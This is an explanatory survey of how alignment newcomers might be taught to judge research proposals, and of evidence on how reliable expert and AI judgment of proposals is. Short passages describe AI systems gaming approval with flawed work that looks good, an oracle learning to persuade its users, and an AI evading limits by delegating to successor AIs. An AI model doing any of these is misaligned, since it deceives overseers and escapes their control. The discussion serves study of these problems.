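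| Explains why | Training strengthens whatever wins approval. Good work wins it, but so does bad work whose faults the reviewer can't see. In one experiment, reviewers with little time approved of more answers after training, although hardly any more of the answers were correct. | Gives a cause, and a result that the old idea can't easily explain |
| Offers a replacement | Approval is a useful reward where reviewers can tell good work from work that only looks good. Elsewhere, people need a better way to check the work before they reward it. | Keeps what was right in the old idea and suggests what to do next |

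A reader of the experiment by Wen and colleagues could still blame the reviewers' hurry, so a teacher might add a case in which reviewers had plenty of time but lacked the skill to find the fault.

The second part is weaker than it would be in physics, where a writer can say that coats do not produce heat. Approval training often does produce good work, so a writer can truthfully reject only the inference that it always will.

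### Predicting before being told

In interactive teaching, students commit to an answer before they hear the right one. In a widely used version called Peer Instruction, the teacher asks a question, and students vote individually, discuss it with their neighbours and vote again before the teacher explains the answer. A student who has voted and argued for the wrong answer is more likely to notice that the explanation conflicts with what they believed than a student who is taking notes.

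The best-known evidence comes from Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods*, who collected results from 62 introductory physics courses with 6,542 students. Most had used the Force Concept Inventory or an earlier version of it. Classes that start with high scores have less room to improve, so Hake calculated each course's normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

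*normalised gain = (average after − average before) ÷ (100 − average before)*

For example, the Arizona State University course that raised its average from 52% to 63% gained 11 of a possible 48 points, a normalised gain of 0.23. The Arizona high-school classes that went from 27% to 48% gained 21 of a possible 73 points. That is nearly twice as many points, but the normalised gain was only slightly higher, at 0.29.

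The 14 traditional courses in Hake's survey had an average gain of 0.23, and the 48 interactive ones had an average gain of 0.48. A gain of 0.48 would have taken the Arizona State students from 52% to 75%. But seven of the interactive courses gained less than 0.3, and no course of either kind reached 0.7.

Hake used talks and email to ask for results, and he acknowledged that this favoured outstanding courses, because teachers seldom report small gains. His survey is good evidence that interactive courses can do much better than lectures, but it doesn't show how much better they do on average.

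Later meta-analyses covered many more subjects. *Active learning's impact on student course performance in STEM varies by type* (Xu, Velasco and colleagues, 2025) combined 134 studies of undergraduate science, technology, engineering and mathematics courses. Students in interactive classes scored 0.52 standard deviations higher on identical or equivalent exams, close to the 0.47 reported in *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics* (Freeman, Eddy and colleagues, 2014).

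The main doubt is whether the teaching caused all of the difference. Reviewers checked 176 of the articles behind the 2014 figure and found that only about a tenth of the studies randomly assigned students to classes, and only a third used the same instructor for both groups. Teachers who choose a new method may be more enthusiastic or more skilled than those who lecture, so their students might have done better anyway.

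The amount of student activity seems to matter. Xu and colleagues found larger gains in courses where students were active for at least two-thirds of class time. *Relative benefits of different active learning methods to conceptual physics learning* (Sundstrom, Gambrell and colleagues, 2025) compared four interactive methods in 31 physics and astronomy courses. Scores rose with all four, but more with SCALE-UP than with Peer Instruction. In SCALE-UP, small groups solve problems and do experiments around shared tables. Typical SCALE-UP classes spent more than 70% of their time on student activities, compared with less than half in typical Peer Instruction classes.

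The evidence is less clear about which activities work best. *The Impact of Active Learning on Student Course Performance in STEM*, a 2026 conference summary of a similar meta-analysis, reports benefits from every type except worksheets and studio classes. SCALE-UP is a kind of studio class, so the two results are hard to reconcile. Xu and colleagues also urge caution about their comparisons between types.

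An alignment teacher could use the same procedure with a question that has a definite answer. For example, if one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that always wins approval, is it better to pick the most approved answer from 100 or from 10,000? Newcomers could vote and argue before the teacher works through the calculation. Many would probably expect the larger pool to be better, and would then have to explain why it isn't.

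### Failing before instruction

Productive failure goes further by giving students a problem they can't yet solve and teaching them the solution only after they have tried. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes a 2012 study of 133 ninth-grade students in Singapore by Manu Kapur, who developed the method. One group spent 40 minutes inventing a formula to decide which of three football strikers scored most consistently over 20 seasons. All three averaged 14 goals a season, with a low of 9 and a high of 19, so neither the average nor the range could distinguish them. Their standard deviations, the usual measure of spread, were about 2.6, 2.4 and 3.4 goals, which makes the second striker the most consistent.

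No group found that formula, but each produced about six attempts. The teacher then compared the attempts with one another and taught the standard solution. The other students had the same teacher and the same amount of class time, but learned the formula first and then practised it. On a test the next day, both sets of students calculated standard deviations about equally well. Those who had tried to find the formula first did significantly better at explaining why it works and at adapting it to a new kind of problem.

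The students stayed in their existing classes, so the groups may have differed from the start. But the result fits a meta-analysis by Tanmay Sinha and Kapur of 166 comparisons with more than 12,000 participants. Trying first improved understanding and transfer by 0.36 standard deviations on average, and by up to 0.58 where the lesson closely followed the method's principles. Kapur's involvement is a reason for some caution, since he developed those principles and he and Sinha had to judge how well each lesson followed them.

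Giving students more guidance during the first attempt may add little to what they learn later. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), another meta-analysis, found that it made almost no difference.

The main reason to doubt that the method would work for alignment is the subject matter. Kapur and Roll say that there is little evidence outside science and mathematics, and that the method has worked less well for general skills that apply across subjects. Judging research proposals may be closer to a general skill than to learning a formula. The method also depends on students being able to judge their own attempts by intuition. Anyone can see that a formula is poor if it ranks an erratic striker first, but newcomers to alignment may find exactly the proposals that fail intuitively convincing.

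If the method does carry over, newcomers should attempt a solution before they read the standard objections, as they do in the builder–breaker exercise. Their first proposals would then help them learn even when the proposals are wrong. However, corrections work less well on people who have thought of reasons for a false belief. A newcomer asked to argue for a single proposal might therefore learn less than Kapur's students, who had to produce several solutions and had no reason to defend any one of them.

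### Comparing two cases

People often fail to apply a lesson from one story to another, as with the general's divided army and the doctor's rays. Dedre Gentner, Jeffrey Loewenstein and Leigh Thompson thought comparing two examples would help, because people looking for what two stories share have to ignore the details that differ.

In a 1999 experiment, management students studied two short negotiation cases that illustrated the same strategy. The strategy was for two sides who disagree about the future to sign a contract whose terms depend on what happens. Some students compared the cases, while others studied them separately. In a face-to-face negotiation afterwards, those who had compared them were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy. The same three researchers published further experiments with novice negotiators in 2003. Comparing cases again worked much better than studying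 them separately, and people who had more help with the comparison used the strategy more often.

A 2013 meta-analysis by Louis Alfieri and colleagues combined 57 experiments and found that comparing cases had an average advantage of 0.5 standard deviations. The advantage was larger when teachers stated the principle after the comparison. It was also larger when the test came immediately, so the main doubt about the method is that some of the benefit may fade.

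This method seems well suited to newcomers who accept an objection and then don't notice that it also applies to their next proposal. A teacher could ask them what the copied AI checker has in common with the three barriers that share an operating system. The teacher could then show them a checker with quite different faults, so that they don't conclude that a second AI is always useless.

The choice of cases matters a great deal. If two proposals both involve a second AI, newcomers may stop at that obvious similarity without finding why either one fails.

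### How long the gains last

Few of these results are good evidence about memory over months or years. Kapur tested his students the next day, and studies of interactive teaching mostly use exams from the same course. Danielson and colleagues found no sign that refutation texts lost their advantage on later tests, and in one experiment the advantage was still there after two weeks. That is encouraging, but a newcomer may not meet the same flaw in a new form until much later.

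Some teaching methods have better evidence of transfer to new problems than others. Kapur's students could adapt their knowledge to a concept they hadn't been taught, and Gentner and colleagues' students used a strategy they had learned in a live negotiation. The negotiation is closer to what alignment newcomers need, because nobody in a negotiation points out which principle applies. A refutation text usually corrects one stated idea, and readers who can reject that idea on a test may still not recognise it in another form.

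### Teaching without an answer key

All of these trials needed tests with right answers. Physics teachers know how hard a truck pushes back on a car, so they can tell whether a student has improved. Alignment teachers often have only a strong objection to a proposal, and they may disagree about how much it matters. Teachers who mark newcomers on whether they reject the proposal may be measuring agreement with the teacher.

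Posner and colleagues also warned that, even in physics, students who lack the standards for judging a new theory can accept it only for non-rational reasons, such as the instructor saying it is true. The risk is greater for newcomers to alignment, because they can't check most objections by experiment and their instructor is more likely to be wrong.

Effective teaching could also spread a mistake. In 2017 a teacher might have written a clear and persuasive refutation text arguing that human feedback would never be useful for training AI. The method would not have stopped readers from believing it, and a test scored against the teacher's opinion would have counted their new belief as learning.

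Teachers can avoid some of this by grading students on what follows from stated assumptions. In the off-switch game, for example, they could ask how often the human has to err before the robot should stop waiting. The correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's views about real AI systems. Teachers could also ask what would have to be true for a proposal to fail, and grade whether it really would fail under those conditions. Neither exercise tests whether the assumptions are realistic, which researchers often disagree about.

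Researchers could also test whether the refutation text on approval works by having half of a group of newcomers read it and the other half read an ordinary explanation of the same objection, then testing everyone on unfamiliar proposals a month later. If the text had the average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, the trial would need about 115 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. That is about five times the number who read each text in Field's survey.

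## Tests of whether expert research judgment is reliable

Teaching newcomers to judge proposals as experienced researchers do is worthwhile only if those researchers judge them well. Psychologists have long studied how reliable professionals' judgment is in other fields, and its reliability seems to depend more on the kind of work than on the professional's confidence.

### When intuition deserves trust

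Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in human judgment, while Gary Klein studied experts with impressive intuitions, such as firefighting commanders. The two psychologists expected to disagree when they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but they mostly agreed.

Both accept Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition, in which a cue brings back something the expert has stored in memory. For example, nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that some infants were developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how they knew, but when researchers asked about specific cases, the nurses described a range of signs, some not yet in the medical literature.

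Kahneman and Klein argue that reliable expert judgment develops only under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to provide valid cues, and people need enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses and firefighters can develop it because infections and burning buildings usually give early signs, and they see many cases. Stock traders also get plenty of practice, but if public information could predict a stock's performance, the price would already reflect it. In a long study by Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

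Confidence is weak evidence that these conditions hold. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. People tend to feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy.

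Expertise is also usually uneven. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Alignment researchers probably have a similar mixture of skills. Working out whether a known counterexample defeats a new proposal is a bit like mathematics, where experts are reliably good. Small experiments also give researchers quick feedback. But judging whether a line of research will help to control systems far more capable than people is more like long-term political forecasting. The outcome is years away and depends on much besides the research, and nobody has seen a previous case.

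Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Research has a milder version of this problem. If a respected researcher dismisses an idea and nobody tries it, the lack of results can look like proof that the researcher was right.

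### Ten researchers and 135 safety proposals

The conditions only help predict where alignment researchers will have good judgment. Baig and colleagues measured that judgment most directly. They built the TASTE test to find out whether AI models can judge safety proposals, and first had to find out how much researchers agree with each other.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety evaluated them. Four of the researchers, working alone, scored each set of three proposals from 1 for a typical language model's idea to 5 for one worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. They had about ten minutes for each proposal, including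 the discussion.

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. Agreement by chance would be 50%.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
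| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Before the discussion, one researcher's preference barely helped predict another's. Discussion did not improve agreement overall. Agreement improved only for judgments that researchers held with strong confidence afterwards, reaching 68% across just 65 comparisons. This was one of six groups, so the result may be partly luck, though it is also plausible that talking to a colleague taught people which of their opinions to doubt.

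Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the reasons researchers disagreed in transcripts of their discussions. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can easily fix both. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and 21% from different views on how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. Two researchers can weigh novelty differently and both be judging well.

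### How filtering raised agreement to 77%

The final version of TASTE contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counts as the right answer, and other researchers' scores agreed with it 77% of the time.

A simple model shows why a filter like this raises agreement. Suppose two researchers each compare many pairs of proposals, and the differences they see follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.4. They will prefer the same proposal 63% of the time. If we keep only pairs where the first researcher sees a difference of two standard deviations, the second will agree 81% of the time. Agreement rises, though neither researcher has become a better judge, because the filter removes close calls, where a small error by either one can reverse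 a preference.

That is a sensible way to build a test, because close calls make poor test questions. But the 77% describes agreement on unusually clear cases, and researchers deciding what to work on have to judge the less clear ones too. The figure is also a rough estimate. The two proposals in a pair often answered different questions, so there was often no second researcher who had scored both, and Baig and colleagues had to combine scores from different people. In the 50 of 92 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Baig and colleagues also limited each proposal to ten pairs, and other ways of applying that limit would have given between 70% and 82%. A single researcher supplied the "right" answer for 38 of the 92 pairs.

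### From agreement to accuracy

How often two people agree limits how accurate they can be on average. When they disagree about which of two proposals is better, exactly one of them is right (assuming that one proposal really is better). If they agree on 53% of pairs, they can both be right on at most that 53%, and only one of them is right on each of the other 47%. Their average accuracy is therefore at most 53% plus half of 47%, or 76.5%.

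| How often two judges agree | Accuracy of each if they err independently | Possible range of average accuracy if they may share errors |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 23.5% to 76.5% |
| 68% | 80% | 16% to 84% |
| 77% | 87% | 11.5% to 88.5% |

The middle column assumes that the judges are equally accurate and better than chance. It shows that judges with some skill can still have low agreement, since two who are each right 62% of the time will agree on only 53% of pairs. But the range in the last column widens as agreement rises, because two people who always agree could be always right or always wrong. Alignment researchers read the same forums and often learned from the same few people, so they probably share some errors.

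TASTE can't narrow the range, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. Its scoring scale describes quality partly by who might have written the proposal, so researchers may have judged whether an idea sounded like an experienced colleague's.

### AI models on the same test

Of the models Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5 did best, choosing the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The others, including the newer Claude Opus 5, did no better than chance.

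The gap between Fable 5's 60% and the researchers' 77% may exaggerate the researchers' advantage, because they could discuss the proposals with a colleague and the models could not. Fable 5 also seems to have had trouble following the scoring guide's instruction to ignore how well a proposal answered its research question. Models often relied on this anyway when both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that answered different questions, which implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

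### Two committees, the same papers

Machine-learning conferences have tested the consistency of expert judgment on a much larger scale. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 26% of them. They repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23%.

Those figures are larger than they sound because the conference accepts so few papers. If each committee accepts 23% of the papers and the two disagree about 23%, then each accepted 11.5% that the other rejected. A paper accepted by one committee therefore had only about an even chance with the other. Two committees choosing at random would have disagreed about roughly 35%, so reviewers' judgments do have something in common. These reviewers had also read finished papers with results, whereas someone judging a newcomer's proposal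 has only the idea.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had run the 2014 experiment, later checked how often other researchers cited that year's submissions. Higher review scores were associated with more citations among rejected papers that were published elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones. Citations are a flawed measure of quality because they partly reflect fashion, but they at least come from people who were not on the committee.

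### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked more than 100 researchers in natural-language processing to write ideas or to review ideas without knowing who had written them. Reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than the researchers' own. The reviewers agreed with one another only 56% of the time about which ideas were among the best and which among the worst, close to the 53% in TASTE. In a later study, Si, Hashimoto and Yang had people carry out the ideas.

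In the 2025 follow-up, 43 researchers each received a random idea written by a person or a model and spent more than 100 hours on it. They wrote short papers on the results, which other researchers reviewed without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and expected effectiveness. The model's ideas lost their earlier advantage, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

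A second set of reviewers, who had more evidence, disagreed with the first about which group of ideas was better. The second scores were still opinions, and a good idea can produce a poor paper if the person assigned to it is unlucky or uninterested. With only 43 projects, the study is also too small to show much about how well the first reviewers ranked individual ideas. But it does show that an idea can impress experts for reasons that no longer hold once someone tries it.

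### Predicting which method will win

Experimental results test expert judgment more strictly than a second opinion does. In another 2025 study, Jiaxin Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of published ideas with the same aim, such as two ways of getting a language model to ignore its safety training, and asked which idea had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The 25 experts they recruited were right 48.9% of the time on pairs from natural-language processing, about the same as chance.

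On the same pairs, a language model that could search for related papers was right 64.4% of the time, and on a larger set of 1,585 pairs it was right 77% of the time. Wen and colleagues had trained it on thousands of earlier pairs. Leading models without this training did no better than chance, even when they could also search for papers.

The trained model did better than guessing, so the descriptions seem to contain valid cues, which is the first of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The experts probably failed because they lacked the second, enough practice with feedback to learn those cues. The model was trained on thousands of pairs, each with the right answer, while a researcher may see the results of a few dozen projects in a career, usually without having written down a prediction first.

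Similar results are common in other fields. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, statistical formulas predicted outcomes better than professionals in 63 studies, about equally well in 65, and worse in eight. Part of the reason is that people are inconsistent. When Lewis Goldberg built a formula to imitate the diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, because a formula treats the same evidence the same way every time.

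The experts had a hard task, though, because both ideas in each pair had already looked good enough for someone to develop and publish. A person who can't rank two reasonable methods may still recognise a hopeless one.

### Finding flaws in a research plan

A more modest task is to judge whether a plan could test its own hypothesis. For *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, keeping the hypothesis and planned experiments but removing the results. They labelled each proposal strong or weak based on the soundness scores reviewers had given the full paper, and used only papers whose reviewers had broadly agreed.

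In a test of 12 language models, the models approved 74.0% of the weak proposals on average when given an ordinary prompt. Telling them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong reduced this to 19.9%, but they then approved only 36.2% of the strong ones. GPT-5.4 approved 75% of the strong proposals with the ordinary prompt and none with the strict one. The strict prompt made the models less willing to approve any proposal, but not much better at telling strong proposals from weak ones. A human critic could make the same mistake. Someone who rejects nearly every proposal will be right about most of the bad ones, and may get a reputation for good taste as a result.

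The results for human experts are more encouraging. Twelve machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results or the reviewers' scores. Based on the percentages Ho and colleagues published, they gave the same verdict as the original reviewers on about 260 proposals, or 80%. Given how often each group called a proposal weak, they would have agreed on about 56% by chance. Agreement between experts doesn't prove that they are right, and leaving out the papers that divided reviewers made agreement easier. But the twelve researchers hadn't seen the results, so it is less likely that good results explain the agreement. Other people can also check specific criticisms, such as that a plan compares a method with the wrong baseline or lets test data leak into training.

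Ho and colleagues also ran a small test with known answers by altering 100 strong proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 had approved 77% of the originals but approved only 1% of the altered versions. It could evidently spot a severe flaw, though it missed many subtler ones in real proposals. Nobody seems to have tried this test with alignment researchers, but it would be one of the few ways to check their judgment against something other than their colleagues' opinions.

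In 2026 Gong, Li and Zhou trained language models on journals' publication decisions, and the models predicted how new research pitches would fare better than panels of editors did. This suggests that editors' collective decisions follow patterns that individual editors don't fully grasp. But a model trained on these decisions will also learn the journals' biases, so it could become very good at predicting rejections, including mistaken rejections of important papers.

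### Research with quick feedback

Experts might do better if they could run experiments and change their minds, as they do in real research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 24 experts and 20 AI models the same eight machine-learning problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate AI system wrote and ran the code for all of them, so programming skill made little difference. Each participant had up to 40 hours on one specialised chip, and an objective score measured the final result.

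Jaffe and Sherburn define taste as efficient use of computing time. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model has twice the expert's taste. They compared each model with the best expert attempt at each problem. The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost.

An earlier model in the same family, Claude Opus 5, had scored near chance on TASTE a few months before. Judges in TASTE had to choose without seeing any results, whereas Jaffe and Sherburn picked problems with quick feedback and easily verified results, so a participant who started with a poor idea could find out and try another. Anthropic's automated researchers also outperformed human ideas on measurable alignment failures this way. Skill at finding a good idea through feedback may not carry over to judging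 ideas without it, in a model or in a person, as one would expect if expertise is patchy.

No beginners took part in the experiment, so it didn't measure how much the experts' experience helped them. If beginners had used the chip almost as efficiently, much of what people call taste in this kind of work would be general intelligence and careful reading of results.

### How much a rejection should count

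Taken together, these tests suggest that a newcomer should give more weight to some kinds of criticism than to others.

| What the critic says | Evidence that experts can judge this | What the newcomer can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Here is a case in which your proposal fails" | Anyone can check the case, so little depends on the critic's taste | Check it, and ask what it assumes |
| "Your experiment couldn't test your hypothesis" | Fairly good: about 80% agreement between people with different information | Ask for the specific flaw and fix it |
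| "That method won't work as well as this one" | Poor for published ideas: experts did no better than chance | Run a small version of both |
| "That isn't a promising direction" | Mostly shared opinion, and not much of it is shared | Ask several people who think differently |

By taste, people most often mean the last kind of verdict, whether a research direction will prove useful, and it has the least evidence behind it. No study has compared alignment researchers' opinions of a research direction with how useful it turned out to be. Their confidence doesn't show that they are right, although strong confidence that remains after a discussion with a colleague may deserve somewhat more weight.

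Asking more researchers makes a judgment more reliable only if their opinions are independent. If each of 11 researchers had a 62% chance of being right about an idea, and they made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 80% of the time. If all 11 had learned to dislike the idea from the same mentor, the majority would be no more reliable than any one of them.

Experts are probably better at rejecting typical newcomers' proposals than these results suggest. Nearly all the ideas in these studies had already been screened, either by authors who thought them worth submitting or publishing, or by Baig and colleagues, who selected the model's best proposals before any researcher saw them. Telling a careful plan from "just turn it off" is much easier than ranking two careful plans. Cortes and Lawrence's results also suggest that reviewers are better at recognising weak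 work than at picking out the best.

Even so, a researcher can be right that a proposal fails as stated and wrong that nobody should work on it, as happened with human feedback. A newcomer can learn to check the argument that a proposal fails. But the claim that nobody should work on it is a forecast about research that nobody has done, and experts have not yet shown that they can make such forecasts well.

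## How researchers are trained: programmes, exercises and first-hand accounts

People need practice with quick, clear feedback to develop reliable judgment, but researchers choosing an alignment problem lack that feedback. Those who train them therefore look for faster feedback, such as a colleague's objection, a mentor's opinion or the result of a small experiment. Most of the evidence that these substitutes work comes from the trainers themselves.

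### Building and breaking a proposal

One person with a notebook can also use the diamond contest's game of builder and breaker as a training exercise. Lauro Langosco (2023) gives instructions in *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most tasks). The builder writes a short plan for avoiding disaster. The breaker then picks the part that feels weakest, imagines in detail how it would go, and looks for one or two flaws that defeat the plan as written.

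Langosco's example starts with an oracle, an AI that only makes predictions and answers questions. It would be very useful, and since it doesn't act in the world, it seems to have no reason to work against people.

The breaker asks what anyone would do with the oracle. Suppose that six months later a rival company builds an AI that acts on its own. That AI could cause a catastrophe no matter how safe the oracle is, and nothing in the plan would prevent it.

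The builder repairs the plan by proposing that developers train the oracle to predict whether a research programme would have catastrophic consequences, and what would happen if someone tried to talk the rival out of pursuing it. People can then use the oracle to learn that a dangerous project is close to completion and to help persuade its owners to stop.

Langosco leaves the next round to the reader. One flaw in the repair is that it weakens the original reason for thinking the oracle safe, because people now act on its answers, probably in a hurry, about matters they can't check. If training rewarded answers that people found convincing, the oracle may have learned to convince them, and they are now asking it for advice on persuasion. The builder could restrict it to questions whose answers people can check, but the breaker would then ask whether those questions are enough to stop the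 rival. The exercise began with "it only answers questions" and has reached the problem with rewarding approval, which the first proposal did not mention.

Langosco adds rules to keep the exercise from becoming a search for excuses to say no. The builder should propose only plans they believe in, because finding a flaw in a plan they already doubted teaches them nothing. The breaker should avoid long lists of far-fetched flaws. A round ends when the breaker has become much more pessimistic about the plan, and the builder should start afresh once the plan depends on dozens of conditions. During the exercise, both should set aside what experts think. They should also show the plan to other people, since anyone can design a security system that they can't break themselves.

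One commenter recommends that the breaker imagine how a human would defeat the plan. If an ordinary person couldn't, the breaker can let that person think ten times as fast and make ten copies of themselves. This keeps the breaker from inventing an AI with vague, unlimited powers.

### The two roles

Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) treats the game as cooperative. Both players want to know which plans could work, but the builder tries to avoid giving up on a good plan, while the breaker tries to avoid accepting a bad one. A good counterexample therefore defeats as many similar plans as possible. If the breaker can find only a fiddly technical objection, the plan is plausible enough to deserve a more detailed argument.

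Demski also suggests measuring how many false assumptions a plan can withstand. Suppose the builder has three separate arguments that the plan is safe, one relying on assumptions A and B, another on B and C, and the third on A and C. If any one assumption is false, one argument still holds, so the plan has a safety margin of one. If the builder has only a single argument that needs all three assumptions, the margin is zero. Demski warns that people can inflate the number by counting weak arguments.

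The game doesn't have to use the contest's worst-case standard. A builder can claim that a plan will probably work, but must then argue that each counterexample is unlikely. The breaker can reply that one unlikely case suggests many similar ones, which together may not be so unlikely.

Newcomers can misread the breaker's objections. Demski says he could easily forgive someone for concluding from the alignment literature that researchers confidently expect AI systems to tamper with their own reward signals. The breaker means that the reward signal alone can't rule out tampering. Someone who learns the objection as a prediction may later reject good plans because of it.

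A commenter on Demski's post thinks the game causes a similar problem. Players who keep assuming that each speculative danger is real can end up in "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". The commenter would prefer to ask which details of training would make a danger real, and then run experiments to find out. Demski replied that the builder is free to make that argument, and that players who treat every counterexample as decisive are playing badly. He may be right about the rules, but trainees learn from how people actually play, so the exercise would still have a serious fault if this kind of bad play were common.

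### The Alignment Game Tree

Wentworth's *MATS Models* (2022) describes a group version, the Alignment Game Tree. He used it to train researchers at MATS, a fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced mentors. Participants list strategies for alignment, how each could fail, repairs for those failures, and how the repairs could fail. Once the list becomes unmanageable, they look for problems that recur on many branches and combine them.

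An unsigned document called *Alignment Game Tree* shows what a finished attempt can look like. On one branch, the builder limits an AI to five minutes of work and few resources so that it can't do much harm. The breaker points out that the AI could pass its task to an AI with no limit, or along an endless chain of five-minute AIs. The builder could forbid it from creating successors, but would need a precise definition of a successor. The builder could instead make the AI care only about finishing within five minutes, so that delegating would earn it a worse score. The breaker answers that defining "care" here may be as hard as aligning the AI.

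Other branches of the same document involve training on human values, mathematical definitions of agency, and groups of people supervising slightly smarter systems. At least five of the objections on the tree start with "How do we know". That could be the recurring bottleneck the exercise is meant to reveal: people can't verify what an AI has learned. But one can ask that question about any plan, so participants might notice only the similar wording. They would need to explain why verification fails on each branch.

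About 15 people filled in one shared document during Wentworth's programme. He enjoyed the chaos, but many participants complained that it was unmanageable. He suggests assigning some people to find flaws, or moving the tree onto sticky notes. He also says he has no idea whether his workshops teach skills that last, although participants reported getting a lot out of doing them once.

Wentworth's best evidence for the method is the career of Paul Christiano, who adopted the builder–breaker approach and within months arrived at the problem Wentworth considers central, how an AI's internal concepts correspond to human ones. Wentworth says Christiano had spent years on dead ends before that. Wentworth doesn't list them, but Christiano's earlier work included research on human feedback, which has turned out to be very useful. The evidence is also a single case, that of a very experienced researcher,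 and it comes from a colleague who had settled on the same problem.

People who propose solutions early may become attached to a favourite. In *The Core of the Alignment Problem is* (2022), a group of Wentworth's trainees describe how they tried to avoid this. They began by arguing in a shared document about what the hardest part of the problem was, and held off on solutions. Classroom research on productive failure, however, supports attempting a solution first. A trainer could combine the two approaches by asking newcomers for several proposals before anyone criticises the first.

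### Predicting a mentor's answer

A mentor can give an opinion on a research idea in minutes, while carrying it out would take months. Neel Nanda compares a mentor's answers to the labelled examples used to train a model. Trainees get few such answers, so he recommends learning as much as possible from each.

Before asking a mentor which of two experiments to run, the trainee writes down the answer they expect and why. If the mentor answers differently, the trainee asks what knowledge or rule of thumb led to that answer, repeats the reasoning in their own words, and asks what they have missed. Nanda calls such paraphrasing one of his most effective ways of learning from people. He also suggests guessing a paper's methods and results before reading them. He warns, however, that even great papers contain flaws and that failed projects seldom become papers.

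Chris Olah, a pioneer of research on the internal workings of neural networks, has written a set of exercises for developing taste. In one, the trainee writes short descriptions of several research ideas, an experienced researcher rates each from 1 to 10, and the two discuss the ratings. The trainee could also rate the ideas first, as in Nanda's step, to show exactly where the two disagree. Olah also suggests interviewing researchers about their taste.

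The reason for a rating matters more than the rating, because a trainee whose mentor dislikes most ideas can predict nearly every verdict by always guessing "no", without learning to recognise a flaw.

Wentworth spent two days of his 2022 programme helping trainees build a "shoulder John", an imagined version of himself whose reactions they could predict. They spent a third day doing the same with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI. The idea comes from *Shoulder Advisors 101*, an essay which says that imagined advisers sometimes give people insights they would not otherwise have had, but also says it has no rigorous explanation for this. Wentworth found that the sessions took a lot of resources and doesn't think most groups should copy them.

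Nobody seems to have tested whether practice at predicting a mentor's judgements improves a trainee's own research. This practice also can't make the trainee more accurate than the mentor. If a mentor picks the better of two proposals 62% of the time, a trainee who has learned to predict the mentor's choices perfectly will also be right 62% of the time. Learning from the results of real experiments could make the trainee more accurate than the mentor.

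### Short projects

Nanda expects researchers to develop judgment about experiments fastest, then about when to abandon a direction, and last about which problem to choose, because these decisions get feedback at different rates. Someone who makes two decisions a day about experiments may see about 500 outcomes in a working year, while someone who chooses a new problem every six months sees two.

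His guide for newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, applies this step by step:

- Learn the basics for a month at most, writing code as well as reading.
- Spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. Copy the idea for the project, for example by repeating a published result and extending it to another model.
- Before any experiment that takes more than 30 minutes, think of alternatives that might answer the question sooner. After two hours without learning anything, try another approach.
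- Spend at least an hour after each project on what worked, what failed and what to do differently.
- Move on to projects of one or two weeks, and drop each one at the end unless it is going very well.

Nanda tells beginners not to worry about research taste at first. He has often mentored people who were too attached to flawed ideas, and says that watching a few of those ideas fail tends to help. He also recommends asking a language model for criticism while pretending that somebody else wrote the work, to avoid flattery. This may help find specific errors, though most models did no better than chance on TASTE.

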